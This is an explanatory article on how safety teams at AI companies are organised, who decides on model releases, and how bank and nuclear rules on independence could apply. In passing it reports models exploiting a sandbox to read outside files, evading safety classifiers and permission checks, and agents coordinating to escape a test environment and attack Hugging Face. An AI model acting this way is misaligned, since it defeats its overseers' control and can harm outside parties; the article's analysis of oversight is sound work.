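# Safety teams inside AI companies: their independence, and what they can do when leadership restricts their testing

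## What internal safety teams do and who decides on a release

Companies that build advanced AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ people to look for dangers in those models before release. A safety team is any group inside such a company that works to find, measure or reduce these dangers, which range from help with biological weapons or cyberattacks to a model acting against the wishes of the people who run it. The team works for the company whose product it examines, and its managers are usually one or two levels below executives who want to release that product.

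### From training to release

The details differ between companies, but the work follows much the same order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes one case fairly fully. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model on how it tested the model and what it found. Both names refer to the same model. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted users.

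Planning begins with the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a test shows one. The framework sets thresholds for these dangers. Subject specialists then choose or build evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, to find out whether the model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's framework, for example, distinguishes a model that could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon from one that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

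Testing starts during training. Anthropic takes snapshots of the model and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because when a model refuses a dangerous question, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered. A red team, a group that deliberately attacks a model or its safeguards to find failures before others do, then tries to get past the protections. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and brought in outside testers for some. One outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for tests, and read files outside it.

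By this stage, employees may already be using the model in their own work. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found the model working around safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous content) and, very rarely, starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs monitored.

After testing, someone has to write the report, which requires judgment. On a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test no longer distinguished between strong models and used simulated people as targets. That reading is defensible, but another specialist might have treated the score as a warning. Whoever has final say over the report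 decides which interpretation it gives.

Safety staff finish by recommending that the company release the model, add safeguards, limit it to certain customers, or wait. InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a user-made summary of Anthropic's documents on earlier models, describes experts writing up their findings and colleagues commenting before a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination of risk. Senior executives normally make the launch decision, which also takes account of customers, costs and competitors. Jonas Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, assigns ultimate responsibility for managing AI risk to the executive in charge of research or product development, and advises against splitting it between several people because each may assume that another is handling it.

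### The kinds of safety team

Outsiders often use "the safety team" to refer to several groups that do quite different work. Safety researchers develop methods for making models honest, controllable or easier to inspect, and may have no part in a particular release. An evaluations team tests the model the company is about to release. Security staff protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and control who can use unreleased versions. Policy staff draft the safety framework and the rules for customers, and deal with governments.

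CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 with people from companies, universities and government, and found that many use the terms "evaluation" and "red-teaming" interchangeably. The difference matters when interpreting a result. An evaluation tries to measure how much a model can do. A red team searches for failures, and can prove that a weakness exists but not that the model has none. CSET also points out that a company's own guesses about likely harms determine whom it puts on the red team and which attacks they try, so a result with no failures covers only the attacks that the team thought to try.

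Internal auditors work less directly with the model than any of these groups. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that people also use "internal audit" loosely for any check a company carries out on itself. In corporate governance, it means a specific function that assesses the company's risk management and reports to the board of directors instead of to management. If evaluators test whether a model can help design a pathogen, for example, internal auditors check whether the evaluators had a sound method and enough access, and whether anyone acted on their findings.

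### Advice, required sign-off and veto

The company's rules determine how much weight a safety team's recommendation carries. In the weakest arrangement, the team only advises, and the decision-maker must hear the advice but is free to reject it. A company lawyer is in the same position when they write an opinion on a planned product but have no power over whether it goes ahead.

When a company requires sign-off, a release waits until a named person approves it. If the head of evaluations must sign the risk report before launch and she refuses, the launch stops. But she works for the chief executive, who can overrule her or have someone else sign. Her refusal still delays the launch and forces a superior to make the decision openly, which is fairly valuable if the company keeps good records.

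A veto is a refusal that management cannot override. Boards have this power over executives. Schuett gives the example of a board blocking a strategic partnership with the military, and notes that a board can also replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety. A safety team has a veto only if the board backs it. Otherwise the team only has a sign-off, because the chief executive can withdraw its power to refuse as soon as the team uses it.

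### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies divide such roles using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2013 as the "three lines of defense". Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, he found no sign that the large technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted it.

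The first line is the people who make and sell the product and manage its risks as part of that job. The second line is specialists who help the first line with those risks and also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit. The first two lines are part of management, while the third answers to the board. In its position paper on the model, the IIA stresses that the lines are roles and need not match the organisation chart, so one team can have duties in both the first and second lines.

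That flexibility is useful for AI companies, whose safety teams do not sort neatly.

| Team | Likely line | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | First | Its methods go into the model and reduce the risk directly |
| Evaluations | Second | It measures and challenges the work of the model's builders; if the builders run the tests themselves, the work is first-line |
| Red team | Second or third | It depends on who commissions the attack: management, or internal audit on the board's behalf |
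| Security | First and second | It operates controls and also advises others on theirs |
| Policy | Second | It drafts rules and frameworks that the first line has to follow |
| Internal audit | Third | It assesses the other teams and reports to the board |

A team's authority can determine which line it belongs to. Schuett places a legal department in the second line if it only gives opinions, and in the first if it is responsible for making the company comply. By the same reasoning, an evaluations team that must approve every release partly owns the decision, so someone else has to check it. Internal audit avoids this problem by making no management decisions, which means it has no veto and depends on a board that has one.

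Schuett would also, on the whole, avoid giving the second-line role to technical safety, ethics and policy teams. They look like natural candidates, but he observes that they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. Executives may therefore believe they have a second line when the people in it see their work as research.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) dropped "defense" from the name of the Three Lines Model in 2020. IIA's *Statements of Position* records a further revision on 8 July 2026, addressed chiefly to boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Doug Mims, 2026), a summary for an accounting firm, explains that the core structure remained.

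### What critics say about the model

The harshest criticism of the model came from the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. *Changing banking for good* (2013) concluded that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks. It found that responsibilities had blurred, much of the system had become box-ticking, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people doing the deals.

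*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) describes how these lines failed in particular banks. At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel kept unauthorised positions for more than a year. The control departments, which were the second line, noticed irregularities and opened several inquiries, but Kerviel gave false answers and nobody pressed him hard enough. At UBS, the internal auditors, who were the third line, found weaknesses at the desk trading American mortgage securities but took months to finish their report.

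Norman Marks argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the 2026 definitions are so broad that finance, information security and even production supervisors could count as second line. He doubts that the model now changes any decision a board or executive would make. The table above partly supports him, since half of its teams could sit in more than one place.

Defenders blame the failures on poor execution. The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, has credited the three lines model with drawing attention to checks and balances, but it also lists disputed accountability and duplicated work among the results, according to Burges Salmon's *FMSB publishes spotlight review on the three lines model*. Proponents cited by the trade publication Risk.net in *The three lines of defence* say the model can prevent serious misconduct if a bank implements it properly and heeds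 the warnings. But the dispute is largely about whether anyone will heed them, and the model alone gives nobody a reason to. Arndorfer and Minto would add external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line, though others reply that more lines create more confusion.

The evidence does not settle the dispute. Schuett found some research on internal audit, but no good study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. He thinks companies would do better to ask how to implement the model well than whether it works. That seems right as far as it goes, and it leaves the model as a way of describing who does what. Such a description can show that a company has nobody in the second line, but it can't make the people in an existing second line effective.

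### The conflict, and why companies need the teams anyway

The problems at the banks all arose because the people under scrutiny had power over the people scrutinising them. The same is true of AI safety teams. Executives who want a model released also decide how many testers the team can hire, how much computing time its evaluations get, and which versions of the model it can access. They have a say in who gets promoted.

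This can happen without bad faith. Arndorfer and Minto write that risk managers in banks formally report to the board but deal with senior management from day to day, and over time may adopt the outlook of the risk-takers around them. They also earn considerably less than the people they are supposed to challenge. The auditors' institute's paper allows second-line teams a direct line to the board, but still describes them as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities".

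Handing the whole job to outsiders would be difficult because of timing and access. Insiders see a model weeks or months before anyone else, including versions that the company never sells. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that current external checks largely do not cover the risks of using a model inside the company before release, which include theft, misuse by staff and harmful actions by the model itself. Anthropic, for example, found through its own monitoring that Mythos 5.1 was evading permission checks during internal work. The paper also cites an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, which leaves an outside examiner little time to learn how a company works before the next model arrives. Companies may also refuse to show outsiders their unreleased research.

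Outside testers catch things that insiders miss, as the sandbox incident showed, but they cannot replace a team with daily access. It therefore matters whether the company leaves that team able to do its work.

### What counts as a restriction

A restriction is a decision by leadership that leaves a safety team with less time, access, resources, scope or freedom to report than its testing needs. The Institute of Internal Auditors says that, to be independent, internal audit needs unfettered access to people, resources and data, and freedom from interference in planning and carrying out its work. A safety team in the second line rarely has these guarantees, but the list helps identify what a restriction has taken away.

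The definition depends on the effect of a decision. Shortening a test is a restriction if the shorter test can no longer support its conclusion, whether an executive does it to hide a bad result or because a competitor has just launched. But no team can test everything, so narrow testing alone does not prove a restriction. CSET notes that most red-teaming looks at a single model in isolation from the systems around it, partly because testers have limited time.

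Reassigning testers can be a restriction on testing or an ordinary choice of priorities. Suppose six people are testing whether a new model could help with biological weapons. Four weeks before launch, the head of research moves three of them to cybersecurity, where the model has improved most. If the safety framework requires a new conclusion about biology and the remaining three people cannot finish the trials needed to reach it, the transfer is a restriction, even if it looked sensible. It is an ordinary choice of priorities if the model differs little from one the team has already tested, quick automated checks confirm this, and the report limits its claims about biology to what those checks support.

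The outcome depends on how much work the testing is judged to need, and people with a launch date will underestimate it. The team therefore has to write down, before the transfer, which conclusions it must reach and what work each one takes. Without that plan, the head of research can always claim that three people were enough.

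## Where safety teams sit in the main AI companies

In the large AI companies, testers send their results to senior executives, who decide whether to release the model. The companies differ in who reviews the results before they reach the executives and what a board can do after the decision. OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July 2026, when the published rules for their work still dated from 2025.

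### OpenAI: from test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised on 15 April 2025, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" would make an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" would open a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

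The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or, if it finds the safeguards inadequate, propose better ones or a more limited release. It should keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk.

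The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members and its chair for one-year terms and provides resources for the testing. Under the framework, leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" by withholding its opinion.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, despite its seniority. Its sign-off is not required, and a chair whose advice annoys the chief executive may not be reappointed for another year. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive, so an executive who overrules the group can't easily hide that from staff.

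Two newer documents add to this without replacing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for compliance in the United States and another, OpenAI Ireland, responsible in the EU. OpenAI Ireland's board oversees the risks there. The document refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who decides on a release. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document on 28 May, the company still called the 2025 framework the foundation of its approach.

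The other is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. That is an improvement on rules aimed mainly at launches. But the post says only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee, and doesn't specify which decisions must go to either body.

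OpenAI's 2025 framework is also out of date. It specified no safeguards for Critical models because the company expected to update it before building one, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until such safeguards existed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that the company was rewriting the framework.

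Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that the company resumed its largest training run on 28 August without having revised the framework. OpenAI had paused some work and added protections, including isolated test environments and tighter controls on the model's weights. The campaign objects that the company improvised these measures when it needed them. The objection is fair, and it bears on who holds power, because the Safety Advisory Group can't hold an executive to a standard for Critical models if the rules don't contain one.

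### OpenAI's head of safety

Johannes Heidecke ran safety systems at OpenAI until July 2026, when the company merged its safety and research organisations and he announced his departure. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which drew on a memo obtained by Wired, the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the former head of alignment, who is vice president of research and safety. A newsletter article, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, adds that Glaese reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, and by mid-August an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain simply "our head of safety".

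In the memo, Chen gave a practical reason for the merger. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen also wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct say in decisions about models and launches. This has some merit, because a team involved during training can change the model, while one that first sees it three weeks before launch can ask for little except a delay.

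The drawback is that Glaese now answers for research as well as safety. Jain's testers and the researchers both work for Glaese, so if the testers want another month with a model that the researchers want to ship, Glaese can settle the dispute before the Safety Advisory Group hears of it. Glaese may settle it well, but everyone above Jain, up to and including Chen, is responsible for both safety and producing the models.

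The merger also came as several senior staff were leaving. Sandhini Agarwal left in July; she had led AI safety teams at the company and was running the Safety Advisory Group in spring 2025. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, among others who had left by mid-August. Achiam had earlier led the mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. OpenAI disbanded that team early in the year and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

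### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), which relayed the report for The Next Web, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work. Separate people were responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

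OpenAI denied it the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin updated the article to note that the two sides agree on the division by subject, and to concede that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

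The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether three groups under one head of safety still amount to a team. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defending the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". That sounds more like a description of a reorganisation than a denial of one. The spokesperson did not mention the post of Head of Preparedness, and it would help to know what happened to it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, OpenAI filled the post earlier in 2026 and still had someone in it in July. The governance framework published in May lists it among the posts that can propose changes to the rules.

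Dividing safety work by subject changes who notices dangers that span more than one subject. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills, able to act for long periods on its own, might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine its ability to track every other risk. Suppose the biology group concludes that a model is safe to release because monitoring will catch anyone who asks it for help with a pathogen, while the cybersecurity group finds that the same model is good at disabling monitors. Both reports can be correct and the release can still be dangerous. In a single team, the head is the obvious person to put the two findings together. After the split, that job falls to Jain, or to the Safety Advisory Group if the reports reach it in time.

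Separate groups may also require different amounts of evidence before they call a model safe, and moving people between them is harder when one subject suddenly needs more testing. An objection may carry less weight if only the cybersecurity lead raises it and the other two leads are satisfied.

However, specialists who sit close to the people building a model learn about changes sooner, and having a single team had not prevented the incident that made the report embarrassing. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's account, assembled from OpenAI's disclosures, around 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. Staff had noticed agents exchanging messages as early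 as May but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, responders connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".

All of this happened before the reported split, so the split did not cause it. The warnings seem to have reached people who each saw only part of the problem. Dividing the work by subject could make that more common unless Jain has staff whose job is to look across all three areas. OpenAI did not say in its reply whether such staff exist.

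### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of board directors who oversee safety, sits above the company's executives. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was originally a member, but he left in September 2024, after the committee had completed a 90-day review and OpenAI had adopted its recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee, which until then could only make recommendations, gained the power to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

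OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 strengthened the committee's position. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, and the committee is part of the Foundation's board. Before allowing the restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions that let the committee "require mitigation measures", up to halting a release, according to The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). OpenAI Group's directors must also set financial interests aside when they decide on safety and security.

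Under the published procedure, the chief executive decides on releases, the committee can look into the decision and demand information, and the board may reverse it. The committee therefore has something close to a veto, but nothing in the 2025 framework makes a release wait for its approval, so a doubtful launch goes ahead if nobody brings it to the committee's attention. Some press accounts go further. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* says the committee has "final authority" over new releases, which is true only in the sense that it can stop one.

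The exact limits of the veto are not public. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision and has not released the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. It is therefore unclear whether the veto covers a decision by leadership to shorten an evaluation, or whether that would count as an internal staffing matter.

Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. It is less clear how the committee would discover a problem itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Without such staff, the committee depends on what executives choose to send it and what its members think to ask for.

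The committee had four members in November 2025: Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, with the right to attend all the company's board meetings and see what that board learns about safety decisions. The other three sat on both boards. They therefore oversee a company they also help direct, which makes it awkward for them to decide whether to delay a profitable launch.

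### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government at what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

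Few directors could read an evaluation report as critically as this member. This makes the committee somewhat less dependent on executives, because someone who knows what a test should have included can notice when part of it is missing. But adding one part-time member doesn't give the committee staff, and that member has limited time to read reports.

The appointment also affects the overlap between the boards. The agreements with the attorneys general required at least one more director, besides Kolter, to sit only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain complained that ten months had passed without one. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to meet the requirement, shortly before the late October deadline.

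In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

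Christiano had a conflict of interest when the Foundation announced his appointment, because he was still a senior technical adviser at the government centre, which tests models from OpenAI and its competitors. According to the announcement, he will recuse himself in his government role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the conflict, but it also removes an experienced evaluator from the government's testing.

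### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 the company gave that post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, then decided together whether to go ahead. If a model needed a decision about a capability threshold, they had to share their conclusion and the evidence with the board before release.

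Version 3 of the policy took effect in February 2026 and moved much of this evidence into Risk Reports, which cover the company's models together. Anthropic updates these reports every few months. The officer still makes the final determination of risk.

This gives Anthropic's officer more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the officer helps make the decision, while the group only advises on it. But Kaplan is also a founder and senior executive of the company whose models he judges. Someone in that position can refuse the chief executive more easily than a hired risk manager could, but also has more to lose if the company falls behind.

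Anthropic's board can replace the executives who make these decisions, and it approves changes to the policy. Unusually, some of the directors are chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The number they can choose has grown over time to a majority. The trustees do not approve releases. Their influence is slow because it comes from choosing directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Christiano was one of the first trustees and served until 2024.

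Executives were a minority on Anthropic's board in April 2026, although critics object that the board is not independent of management. Two of the seven directors were executives: Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Yasmin Razavi came from Spark Capital, an investor in the company. The Trust had chosen the other four: Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, Reed Hastings of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis.

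The criticism was stronger in 2023, when the Trust had not yet chosen any directors, but part of it still applies. Most of the four directors made their careers running large companies, and none is known for work on AI safety, so they may find it hard to challenge Kaplan or Amodei on a technical judgment. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has technical experts and an explicit power to stop a release, but most of its members in 2025 also sat on the company's board.

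### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so its safety staff work several levels below the board that could overrule its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous capability go to internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and the Responsibility and Safety Council. A September 2025 revision extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of a model.

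One of the company's arrangements deserves copying. According to its technical reports on the Gemini models, people outside the model's development team run "assurance evaluations" before release. The developers receive only the broad findings and never see the test questions, so they cannot train the model to pass. The results go to the Responsibility and Safety Council. However, the testers and developers both still work for Hassabis.

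Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, gives the decision to release a model to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive the capability assessment and a recommendation on whether the company can release the model safely. The Office of Responsible AI, led by Natasha Crampton, sets the company's internal rules. It is part of legal and corporate affairs, separate from the engineers, so it is less exposed to product deadlines but also works less closely with the models. The board committee for environmental, social and public policy matters also oversees responsible AI.

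Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with other specialists joining as needed. An unnamed "leadership team" can then approve the release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Meta has since issued a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The board is a weak check under either framework, because Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair and controls a majority of the shareholder votes. A director who tried to stop a release against his wishes could lose their seat.

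Elon Musk has similar control over xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026. The Risk Management Framework that xAI published in August 2025 provides for "risk owners", employees responsible for particular risks, but does not name them. An employee who thought a test was inadequate would know which risk owner to approach only if the company had told them separately.

### The six arrangements compared

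The table gives the date of the evidence for each company because reporting lines can change without announcement. "Not named" means the company's framework describes a role without identifying who holds it.

| Company | Head of safety testing and superior | Who reviews results | Who decides on release | What the board can do | Gaps in the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 rules; people as of August 2026) | Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Advisory group's members not named; exact limits of the committee's power and any staff it has not public |
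| Anthropic (policies of 2025 and February 2026; board as of April 2026) | Jared Kaplan oversees the policy as Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer, with staff reports | The officer and the chief executive | Approve policy changes and replace executives; the Trust chooses most directors | Who leads each evaluation team not named in the policy |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Not named in the framework | Internal safety councils | Executives, after council review | Alphabet's board has its ordinary powers over executives | Individual council decisions not public |
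| Microsoft (2025) | Natasha Crampton leads the Office of Responsible AI; head of model testing not named | Staff who prepare the recommendation | Executive officers or delegates | A board committee oversees responsible AI | Deciding officers not named |
| Meta (February 2025 rules, since replaced) | Not named | Research and product teams, with other specialists | A "leadership team" | Ordinary powers, but Zuckerberg controls most votes | Members of the leadership team not named |
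| xAI (August 2025 rules) | Not named | "Risk owners" for particular risks | Not named | Ordinary powers of SpaceX's board, under Musk's control | Risk owners not named |

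## Making a safety team independent of the people it tests

Banks and nuclear plants also employ people to check their colleagues' work, and regulators have written rules to keep those people independent. An AI company could copy most of these rules without waiting for a new law. The rules cover who appoints and removes the head of the team, who sets that person's pay, who controls the team's budget and computing power, what the team can see, who can change its test plan, and who hears its findings without management present.

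Such rules protect what US bank regulators call "effective challenge". Banks rely on statistical models, for example to estimate how many borrowers will default, and someone has to check that the models work. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need technical skill, enough independence to stay objective, and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change". A tester who works for the model's developer may not be independent enough, and an outside professor has too little influence if nobody has to read the professor's report.

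The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly with other regulators on 17 April 2026. It replaced the 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is weaker than its language suggests, because regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast.

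The guidance also bases the quality of a check on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A new organisation chart won't necessarily fix bad testing. But even a rigorous reviewer needs access to the model, enough time and job security, and the six decisions determine who can take those away.

### Who appoints and removes the head

The simplest arrangement is for an executive to appoint the head of safety testing and have the power to dismiss them. The executive knows the candidates, will work with the person every day and can act quickly if the work is poor. But an executive who dislikes a finding can also replace the person who reported it, and a successor who knows this may be reluctant to report similar findings.

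Under the OCC's (2023) guidelines for large American banks, a chief risk executive sits one level below the chief executive, and the board or its risk committee approves "all decisions regarding the appointment or removal" of that person. Nobody who runs a business unit may oversee the risk staff. The chief executive can still propose a candidate they can work with, but has to explain a dismissal to people outside management.

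Requiring the board to approve the dismissal of a safety team's head gives no protection if the directors approve whatever the chief executive asks for. An executive might also push the head to resign by splitting the team, moving its best people or making the head report to a new manager, which would leave the board no dismissal to consider. A company copying the rule should therefore also require board approval for major changes to the head's job.

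The bank guidelines may soon apply to far fewer institutions. They cover banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion. According to KPMG (2026), the OCC expects this to reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8. The OCC (2026) did not include the change among the final rules it listed between April and 1 September. The proposal concerns which banks are large enough to need the guidelines, so it isn't much evidence against the protections themselves, but it shows that a regulator can consider them too burdensome for a bank with $600 billion in assets.

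*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes giving AI safety teams the protections of independent government agencies. The leaders of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause, meaning for serious failings and not policy disagreements. Caputo would protect members of OpenAI's Preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group from removal and have the board ratify their appointments. Caputo adds that one-year terms leave the advisory group little time to build institutional memory.

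If a company can fire its head of testing only for cause, it may be stuck with a bad one. It would have to define "cause" to include incompetence but not delaying a launch, and the two could be hard to tell apart when executives blame the delay on incompetence. Caputo accepts that independent safety staff would slow decisions, and that American courts had been turning against independent agencies for much the same reason. The argument for independence is that a company's profit motive can diverge from the public good, so someone inside the company needs protection to defend the public good.

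The harder problem is who enforces the protection. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and the board was being replaced. Caputo rightly takes this as evidence that independence must exist inside the company as well as on the board. But a head of testing who relies on the board for protection could lose that protection when the directors change.

### Who sets the pay

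When a manager sets a tester's bonus, the tester can work out that a difficult report might reduce it, even if the manager never makes a threat. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) addresses this problem at bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets by requiring the chief risk officer's pay to be "consistent with providing an objective assessment of the risks taken". A rule reproduced by CustomsMobile applies the same wording to smaller holding companies, and a similar rule on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, covers the American operations of foreign banks.

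The requirement sets an aim but lets the bank decide how to meet it. The OCC guidelines go further by requiring the board or its risk committee to approve the chief risk executive's pay and any change to it each year. This makes it harder for a chief executive to quietly punish the risk executive for what they report. It doesn't protect the people who carry out the tests, whose promotions still depend on ordinary managers.

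Shares also make independence harder in AI companies, where they can be a large part of senior staff's pay. Suppose a head of testing holds shares worth $5 million, and a delayed launch would cut the company's value by a tenth. Recommending the delay would cost them $500,000, even if the board has approved their salary and nobody pressures them.

Paying the head of the safety team entirely in cash would protect them from losing money when the company's share price falls, but the company would then struggle to recruit someone whom a competitor would pay in shares. Shares that the head can sell only after many years are a reasonable compromise, because they would lose value if a careless release caused an accident. These shares would still reward the head for the company's commercial success, so the board should at least avoid tying the bonus to launch dates or sales targets.

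### Who controls the budget and computing power

A safety team can get its money from the research budget, its own board-approved budget, or a separate fund. Using the research budget is efficient because the head of research can move people and machines to wherever they are most useful. But that person then has to decide whether a disputed test is worth setting back their own project.

Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the American rule on quality assurance at nuclear plants, requires the people who check safety-related work to have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom to identify quality problems". They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". These quotations come from the text reproduced by TECO-Westinghouse, a motor manufacturer. Both requirements remain in the copy on CustomsMobile,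 last checked for updates on 26 August 2026.

Under that second requirement, quality inspectors can have budgets and deadlines, but their superior must be senior enough to put safety first when a deadline conflicts with it. That superior can be part of management, so an AI company could follow the rule by having its testers report to an executive who isn't responsible for the launch date. The rule's weakness is the word "sufficient", because a plant and its regulator can argue over how much independence is enough.

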